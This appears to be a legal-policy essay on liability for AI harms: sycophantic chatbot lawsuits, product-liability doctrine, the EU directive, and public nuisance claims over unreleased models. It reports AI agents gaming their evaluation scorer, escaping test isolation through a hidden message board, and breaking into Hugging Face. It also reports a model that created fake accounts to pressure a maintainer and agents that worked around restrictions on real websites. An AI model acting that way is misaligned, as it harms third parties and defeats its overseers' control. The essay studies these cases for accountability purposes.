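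OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a model can raise its approval rating without becoming more helpful. The results of automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

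Anyone injured by the update would have an unusually strong design-defect claim. The previous version was an available alternative, and OpenAI showed it was practical by restoring it. The company's specification at the time also prohibited sycophancy, so the victim could show that OpenAI itself considered the behaviour a fault.

The victim would still have to show that a version with the fault caused the injury. Florida cites OpenAI's admission in discussing Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. But Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the admission is weak evidence about his death unless earlier versions of GPT-4o had the same fault. Seven lawsuits that Fortune (2025) described that November claim more broadly that OpenAI originally released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Documents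 proving those warnings would help families like Raine's more than the admission about the later update.

### Is software a product?

The defect tests apply only if a court decides that an AI system is a product. American courts have traditionally excluded professional services, such as a doctor's advice, and have been reluctant to include ideas. Sharkey gives the example of readers who fell seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and could not use product liability against its publisher. Courts have, however, treated aeronautical charts as products. An AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and it is hard to say whether its answer was more like the book or the charts.

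Sharkey would ask instead whether the technology is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. Under this test, software that a company sells unchanged to millions of people would be a product, while software made for a single customer might be a service. This makes sense for wrong objectives because a fault in a widely used model can affect all its users. The clinic's scheduler would probably count as a product if the supplier sold the same program to many clinics, but an agent trained on one law firm's files might not.

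The best-known American ruling on a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, favours victims. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claim and rejected the company's argument that software could not be a product, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that treating a chatbot as a product may also make it harder for companies to claim the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post.

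The ruling has limited weight. The judge decided only that the claim could proceed, not that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the case then settled, along with others in four states, before any appeal court could review the reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI is now in bankruptcy, which raises the judgment-proof problem.

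The question has come up again in California, where Adam Raine's parents are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought their case and others before a single judge. There were 12 cases in February and 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these choices are defects.

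Lawsuits against social media companies offer precedents for both sides. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court in *Jacobs v. Meta* treated Facebook as a service, while the federal court handling many of the social media cases examined each disputed feature separately. Sharkey describes a California court that rejected product liability because users' experiences of the platforms differed. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle for people harmed by chatbots, because no two users have the same conversation.

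The federal court's approach is better suited to claims about wrong objectives. A claim that a company trained its chatbot to seek approval concerns how the company built the system, even if the harm came through words. The distinction between products and ideas should matter even less for an agent that breaks into a computer, because the victim would be complaining about what the agent did.

### What the developer must have foreseen

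A company will often argue that it could not have predicted what its AI system did. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact course of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was severely burned in an unexpected explosion. The House of Lords still held the defendants liable, because they could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on the lamp. American courts mostly take a similar approach.

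The outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. The scheduler's supplier may not have predicted that the software would cancel the bookings of patients with poor attendance records, but it could have foreseen that software with the power to cancel appointments might deprive patients of care. A court using this broader description would probably find the harm foreseeable. Researchers have also warned about reward hacking for a decade, so developers can hardly claim surprise when models find unwanted ways to score well.

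Florida's attorney general makes the broadest version of this argument, citing warnings by OpenAI's leaders that AI could cause human extinction as evidence that they knew ChatGPT could do harm. These warnings are too general to be much use, because someone could believe that AI might cause extinction without knowing that a chatbot may encourage a lonely teenager's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's internal reports about sycophancy would be far better evidence.

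A ruling in another case against OpenAI supports the narrower approach. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful-death suit while the California cases went ahead. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. His reasoning suggests that knowing about one kind of harm may not make a developer liable for another, though he did not rule on OpenAI's liability.

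OpenAI relies on foreseeability in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company says it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to sustain against seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). But much of the families' case is about how OpenAI responded to a dangerous user, which would matter even if the model's objective were perfect.

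### Several possible causes

Victims must also prove that the defect caused their injury, which is difficult when several parties contributed to the injury. In the clinic's case, the supplier gave the scheduler the power to cancel bookings and the clinic told it to reduce the missed-appointment rate, so each could blame the other. The supplier may also have built the scheduler on another company's model, and that company could say its model did exactly what the clinic asked.

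Product law has dealt with similar arguments about physical goods. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, which Sharkey discusses, a manufacturer supplied turbines without asbestos, and other companies' asbestos parts were added later. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine manufacturer could still have a duty to warn workers about the danger. Sharkey argues that an AI developer may similarly be liable for what others do with its system if the developer had reason to expect that use. The scheduler's supplier should expect clinics to ask for fewer missed appointments, since that is an obvious reason to buy a scheduler. The developer of the underlying model knows much less about clinics, so it would have a better defence.

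Causation is especially hard to prove when a chatbot gives dangerous encouragement to someone who was already in distress. Investigators could replay the conversation, as AISI's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident. Suppose the flattering version of a model gave dangerous encouragement in 30 of 100 replays, and the previous version in 10. The update would account for 20 of the 30 dangerous replies, or two-thirds. It would then more likely than not have caused the reply the victim received, which would meet the usual standard of proof in a civil case. If the numbers were 15 and 10, the update would account for only a third of the dangerous replies, and the victim would not meet that standard. To meet it, the victim would generally have to show that the update more than doubled the rate of dangerous replies. Some American courts apply the same arithmetic to injuries from drugs and chemicals.

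A replay can show what caused a reply, but not how the person would have behaved without it. The families would need other evidence for that, such as the person's messages and the order of events. Replays also depend on the developer keeping old versions of its models and giving victims access to them.

### Finding a safer design

The social media cases suggest what a successful design claim looks like. Law360's *Top Personal Injury, Med Mal News* (2026) reports a landmark verdict over social media addiction in the first half of 2026. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* lists endless scrolling and notifications timed to bring users back among the alleged defects in the litigation against Meta, Facebook's parent company. These platforms resemble systems with wrong objectives because their designers aimed for attention rather than users' well-being. But engineers chose each feature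 and could have chosen differently, so a jury could easily imagine a safer product.

A fault that comes from training is harder to present this way. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that victims may struggle to propose a safer design when they cannot trace a model's output to any particular piece of programming. The difficulty depends partly on how the objective went wrong. If someone wrote down the wrong goal, as the clinic did, the alternative is to write a better one. If the training signal was at fault, as in the ChatGPT update, the developer may be able to remove or change it. But if the signal was right and the model still learned the wrong goal, there may be no known training method that would have prevented this.

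Victims can often avoid this difficulty by proposing a safer system around the same model. The scheduler's supplier could have required a receptionist to approve each cancellation, even if nobody knew how to give the scheduler the right objective. Raine's parents make a similar argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to stop dangerous conversations about self-harm. This is one of the strongest points in their case because it relies on technology the company had already built.

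Florida pleads all three tests for a design defect, but its proposed alternatives are less precise. It says OpenAI could have left out the harmful features, followed its scientists' advice on testing, and kept its safety teams. More testing might have led to a safer design, but it is not itself a design. The argument about safety teams fits better with Florida's separate negligence claim.

Outside safeguards, such as filters or approval steps, are less convincing for the agents that Cohen and colleagues describe, which might find ways around them. The only safe alternative might be not to release such an agent. A court using the risk-benefit test could still decide that the agent's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the *Restatement*'s stricter test, the developer could usually avoid liability by showing that nobody knew how to build a safer agent, so product liability would be weakest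 for the agents that are hardest to make safe.

### Lawsuits as a source of safety information

Lawsuits could reveal hazards in AI systems, as they do with drugs. Sharkey argues that this is especially useful while a technology is new and regulators do not yet know what to require. Manufacturers must also warn customers about serious dangers that they discover, or should have discovered, after a sale, so developers have a reason to keep monitoring their systems.

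Sharkey has since developed this argument using the FDA's experience with medical devices that contain AI. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* bars most state-law product liability claims over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. Claims against AI developers could be barred in the same way if Congress created an approval system modelled on the FDA's. Sharkey's solution, explained in The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, is to allow lawsuits over risks that the agency did not consider when it approved the product. A hidden objective discovered after approval would be one such risk.

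This is a promising use of liability, but lawsuits often end without revealing much. Social media companies have been settling claims, often on confidential terms, and more than 9,000 cases were pending in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Social Media Companies Continue To Settle Lawsuits For Millions* (2026). The *Garcia* settlement also ended the case before a trial could examine how the company had built its chatbot. Courts are also slow. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the ChatGPT litigation to last for years, whereas OpenAI found and withdrew its flattering update within days.

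A settlement could help regulators if the company had to give them its test results and incident records, even if the amount it paid remained secret. Otherwise the lawsuits may compensate some families but reveal little about how to prevent the next injury. Ramakrishnan is also concerned that developers who fear lawsuits will avoid looking for new dangers.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by accusing a company of deceiving consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and four of its ten counts rely on the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On these counts, the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or propose a safer design, and it can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

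Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent on its chatbot. They also mention agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack.

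A deception claim is practical when a company knew its system had a wrong objective and concealed it. It is much less useful if the company was honest about the risks or did not know about the fault. Companies might also respond to such claims by promising less about safety without making their products safer. Florida was therefore sensible to include design-defect claims as well, although they will be harder to prove.

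### The European directive

The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and updated them in 2024. The update, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, settles several issues that American courts are still debating. Article 4(1) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the supplier's. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

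Under Article 7, a victim must show that the product lacked the expected safety but need not propose a safer design. Article 7(2)(c) requires the court to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. Recital 32, part of the directive's introductory explanation, adds that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 32 is the clearest support in either legal system for treating a wrong objective as a defect.

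The directive also makes technically complex cases easier to prove. Under Article 10(4), a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim would face excessive difficulty in proving them and can show that they are likely. The patient in the clinic's case would not have to explain how the scheduler's algorithm worked. The supplier could still rebut the presumption. The presumption in Article 10(2)(c) would probably not help her, because it applies to obvious malfunctions and the scheduler appeared to be working well.

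The supplier also could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the clinic's badly chosen target. Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even when a third party also contributed to the harm. The supplier might be able to recover some of the money from the clinic afterwards. An AI company that issues a harmful update would remain responsible under Article 11(2), even if the original version was safe.

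The most important defence for AI developers is in Article 11(1)(e), which covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The scheduler's supplier could not use this defence, because anyone could have found the fault by counting patients. A developer might succeed if no available test could have revealed its model's objective. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it after release, so if researchers invented a test that could reveal the objective, the developer would lose the defence from then on. Article 18 allows member states to restrict the defence, subject to conditions.

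The directive's limits on compensation will matter just as much for AI agents. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to people, not companies, and Recital 24 explains that the directive creates no liability for purely financial loss. A company could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in by somebody else's agent, and a person whose agent lost their savings in a bad trade would have to sue under other national laws.

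## Can serious harm happen before a system is released?

Most of a manufacturer's duties under product-safety law begin when it places a product on the market. But an AI model under test can affect people outside the company if it has an internet connection or manages to get one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

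### What European law exempts

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service (Article 2(8)). Legislators excluded this work to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to Recital 25.

Work covered by the Article 2(8) exemption must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that accidentally gets out of a simulation fits this definition poorly, because nobody meant to test it on the outside world. A developer that deliberately gave an agent live internet access would have more trouble claiming the exemption.

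The exemption also ends when a system enters service, which under Article 3(11) can happen when a company supplies the system for its own use. Apollo Research argues that the Act can therefore apply once a developer puts a system to work internally. It might also apply when staff in Europe use the output of a system running abroad. If a developer's engineers in Paris write code with an unreleased model, the developer might have duties that it would not have if they were only testing the model.

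Recital 97 adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. An agent that stole personal data would affect people's rights, but the developer might learn that it had lost the exemption only after the theft. The Commission's position that the duties on advanced models begin with training is easiest to defend for models that companies eventually sell. If a company never sells a model or puts it into service, it is unclear what would make the duties apply.

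The Product Liability Directive's exemption for products that were never placed on the market or put into service, in Article 11(1)(a), also depends on what counts as putting into service. The directive defines this as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if the product was not already on the market. A victim could argue that an AI company's own evaluation is such a use, but the argument would probably fail if the company ran the evaluation on American servers. The victim could still sue for negligence under national law, because the directive does not affect those claims.

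### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a large cybersecurity evaluation of several models, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with one another and get online. They attacked Hugging Face until it cut them off on 13 July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it started.

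According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also took full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they broke into a total of four accounts on four public services.

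The known damage was modest for an attack on this scale. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noticed that the agents ran potentially destructive cloud commands only as simulations. Most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

The attack also involved both released and unreleased models. Most of it was carried out by a research-only model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. A court applying a market-based exemption might have to excuse the damage done by Internal Model 1 and consider liability for the damage done by GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both models' agents took part in the same attack.

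### What the agents were after

Each agent in the evaluation had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

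Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents broke into the company to get around a check on their method, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and their scores did not improve.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the work, which is reward hacking. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the cheating was concentrated on tasks the agents had little chance of solving honestly.

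OpenAI also found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that the training reinforced it. This suggests that the model learned to seek a passing result by whatever means worked, which is a misspecified objective. Only OpenAI has provided evidence for this explanation, because the METR investigation did not cover training.

The agents only partly resembled the reward maximiser that Cohen describes. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own reward would not normally do that, although the group often recruited agents with little of their budget left to lose. Agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined anyway.

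The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact their report. Their conclusion about motive is still fairly well supported, because the messages, private reasoning and actions of the agents they investigated mostly point to the same motive.

### Other tests and internal use

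Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* that, after the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed that Claude had got into three companies' systems.

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July, it switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the model had internet access from the start. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted, while Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In the later replay, the model continued its attacks despite evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. If the maintainer had suffered a loss, they would have had to decide whether to sue the government body that ran the test or the company that trained the model,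 and each could have blamed the other.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

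Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so an exemption for unreleased models might not have covered it. Companies keep testing models after release, and a test can endanger outsiders whether or not customers can use the model.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents.

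Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 for 80 incidents or $2.5 billion for a million misled customers.

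The claim that the attack was foreseeable looks fairly strong. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI could reply that the agents found flaws nobody knew about, so a carefully built test environment might also have failed. But that would not explain why the company started a new evaluation after agents had already escaped.

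OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and improved safeguards, as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) and the Associated Press reported. His reply is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it could backfire as a legal defence, because OpenAI should have foreseen a problem that every laboratory had identified. American courts have also long refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios for weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them.

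Other states have put pressure on OpenAI without suing over the attack. Pennsylvania Attorney General David Sunday's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of attorneys general who asked the company to explain what had happened. Sunday warned about powerful systems that are "released without sufficient safeguards", although OpenAI had never released the main model.

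### Why public nuisance can reach an unreleased model

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a clear road, clean water or general safety. Under 1872 provisions of California's Civil Code, the interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end it.

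Public nuisance law suits an unreleased model because it concerns conduct and its effect on the public, so the state does not have to identify a product, a sale or a defect. A factory that pollutes a river can create a nuisance before it has sold anything. California argues that OpenAI's testing similarly endangers anyone who depends on a computer network.

States have also used public nuisance law against products, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. One reason it gave was that a manufacturer generally loses control of a product after selling it.

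OpenAI could not use that argument about the July attack, because it was running the agents itself. Keeping a model in the laboratory may therefore make a nuisance claim easier to win, even though it weakens a product liability claim. Florida's suit over ChatGPT also includes a public nuisance claim, according to PPC Land (2026), but OpenAI could argue there that users' choices contributed to the harm. The Florida Attorney General is also trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable, so the suit may test how far responsibility extends beyond the company.

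California's main difficulty is showing harm to the public. The July attack mostly hurt one company, and a judge may decide that break-ins at several private businesses do not amount to a public nuisance. The outcome could therefore depend on the other incidents. The state can describe a continuing danger if agents repeatedly reached outside systems, but its claim is much weaker if most of the 80 losses of control stayed inside OpenAI.

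### Whether existing law is enough

California's existing AI law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, but the state brought its case without a new one. This supports the view that older laws are flexible enough to deal with harm from unreleased systems, although each kind of legal claim faces a serious obstacle in a case like this one.

| Claim | Main obstacle | What a successful claim could bring |
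|---|---|---|
| Product liability | OpenAI never sold the main model | Compensation |
| Computer hacking | Someone must have intended the break-in | Criminal penalties or compensation |
| Negligence | The losses may be purely financial | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | The harm or danger must affect the public | Court-ordered changes |
| Deceptive business practices | The company must have misled people | Penalties and court-ordered changes |

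The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was written for human intruders. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who handles hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an agent does not count as a person and that a victim would probably fail to show that a language model "intended" to break in (summarised in 凤凰网科技, *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？*, 2026). OpenAI did not intend the attack either. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) also found no clear answer in current law.

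Negligence requires no such intention, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles began in 2015, nearby businesses sued over income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover that income in negligence without injury or property damage. Hugging Face might face the same objection if it sued over the cost of investigating the attack.

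Victims may also prefer not to sue. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNN that he did not want to take OpenAI to court, although he thought companies should be held accountable for such mistakes. By early August, Anthropic had not named the three companies that Claude broke into, and none had come forward. If victims are unwilling to sue, compensation claims do little to discourage careless testing, so lawsuits by state officials become more important.

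OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks before California acted, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 30 September 2026). On the same day, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described a warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic told investors that it could face large and unpredictable claims if agents caused harm while acting for users, and that responsibility for agents' actions was unsettled, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

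The warning suggests that Anthropic's lawyers found no settled rule to rely on. It does not mean that the company expects to lose such cases, because companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus in case investors sue over anything left out. The warning concerns agents working for customers, whose contracts divide some of the responsibility, but a stranger whose computer an agent attacks during a test has no contract with the developer.

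If California wins, a judge might still go beyond punishing OpenAI for the past and require better monitoring of every future test, which would resemble regulation of that one company. Other developers would probably take notice. But if the state had asked a judge in June to stop OpenAI's testing, there would have been little public evidence of danger. Existing law probably covers some harm from unreleased systems, but it is unlikely to be used until an agent's behavior has already shown the danger. That may be acceptable when an attack does limited damage, but it would be far too late for the disasters that Cohen and colleagues describe.

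The strict-liability proposals of Weil and others would make compensation more certain, but they too would apply only after the harm.

### Industries that need permission before they sell

Some industries need official permission long before they have anything to sell. Drug companies, for example, need it before testing a drug on people. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation also requires member states to ensure that insurance or a similar arrangement covers participants injured by a trial. Someone harmed by an unsold drug therefore has a source of compensation, which Hugging Face did not have after the July attack.

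Nuclear law applies to the site. Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a site licence to build or operate a reactor, even one that won't produce electricity for sale. Imperial College London needed a licence for Consort, a small research reactor that generated no electricity. The regulator attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, covering the site from design to decommissioning.

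Licensing each AI experiment, as the FDA does with drug trials, would be slow. A laboratory that proposed 100 evaluations a month and waited 30 days for each approval would always have about 100 on hold. A site licence would be more practical. The regulator would approve the laboratory's isolation, monitoring and emergency procedures, and the laboratory could run any number of tests within those conditions.

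A licence of this kind would also avoid part of the problem with testing a model's goals, because an inspector who cannot identify an agent's goals can still check whether its computer can reach the internet and whether anyone is monitoring it. Capable agents may still find flaws that the inspector missed. But a condition requiring the developer to stop testing after an unexplained internet connection might have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's agents had been getting online since May.

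Isolation would not have helped in the UK institute's test, which deliberately gave the model internet access. A licence would need separate conditions for such tests, perhaps including a list of outside systems that the model may contact. The licence would have to bind public testing bodies as well as developers.

### Inquiries and proposals in Europe

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe, while the European Commission looks into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, said that the Commission had asked companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their compliance with the AI Act. He added that several members of the European Parliament think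 the law does not fully protect people and businesses from companies' experiments. Kim van Sparrentak's proposed liability act would cover testing for this reason.

The Commission has a better legal basis for investigating GPT-5.6 Sol than for investigating Internal Model 1. If OpenAI supplies Sol in Europe, it must assess and reduce that model's systemic risks. But OpenAI could argue under Article 2(8) that the Act never applied to Internal Model 1 because the model was used only in research.

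Legislators could remove that argument by ending the exemption for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act already presumes systemic risk. University researchers working with small models would remain exempt, while the largest developers would have duties during testing whether or not they planned a release. The change would not help victims recover money, and the Commission would still have to find out that a secret model existed.

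## Is the harm limited, and do small failures come first?

Extending the law to unreleased models would help only if regulators had time to act on what they learned. They usually have time with ordinary products, because an early failure harms a few people and reveals a defect that the other units share. The agents that broke into computers in 2026 also did fairly limited damage and left detailed records. People who would adapt existing law expect more capable systems to keep giving such warnings, but people who would ban some systems outright doubt it.

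### Why most product failures stay small

Suppose a home boiler has a valve that sometimes sticks and causes a flood. The water damages one house and perhaps the one next door. Valves wear at different rates, so the maker hears about the first few floods while nearly all its other boilers are still working. It can then stop selling the boiler and replace the valve in those already sold.

The maker gets this warning only because the boilers fail at different times. Suppose it has sold 1,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding on any given day. If the floods are independent, the maker will hear of about 30 floods in the first month, and the chance of ten or more on a given day is about one in nine million.

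Now suppose that a particular event makes all the boilers flood together, and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day. The average is still one flood a day. But the maker has a 97% chance of seeing no floods in the first month and a 69% chance of seeing none in the first year, and its first failure will flood a thousand houses.

### How AI could weaken these limits

A boiler stays where it is installed, but an AI agent that lacks something it needs may look for it elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives an early example from 8 May 2026. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, so it tried to break into one of the few services available to it. It failed, but other agents reached the internet later that month. Agents have therefore already been observed going beyond their tasks. Nobody has yet documented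 an agent gaining access that people could not take back, so the argument that this could happen still rests on reasoning about more capable systems.

Copies of a model can also fail together because they share their training. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs of one test. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Four human testers might well have disagreed about whether to continue. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face are a larger example, but they were exchanging messages, so they may have influenced one another. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, exposed a great many people to the same fault at once, though the effects were probably mild for most of them. A sudden,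 destructive failure by copies that have no contact with one another is still a theoretical risk.

Withdrawing a model can be difficult even for the company that owns it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and three days later it reported that it had shut down the models in the responsible family. It then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. No company can recall published weights, though that a published model will turn out to be catastrophically dangerous is still a forecast. Kahn mentions Anthropic's warning that small models might soon be able to copy themselves, which would make even unpublished models harder to withdraw.

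### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how regulators learn from failures, and how many people can die in the process. The aircraft entered service in 2017 with a control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

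The sensor was faulty, but MCAS worked as designed, and a function meant to keep the aircraft safe flew it into the sea. The crash is therefore a partial parallel to a misspecified objective.

A smaller failure had occurred the previous night, when a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

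In November 2018, after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the 737 MAX flight manuals. An internal FAA analysis in December estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sequence of events, killing 157 people.

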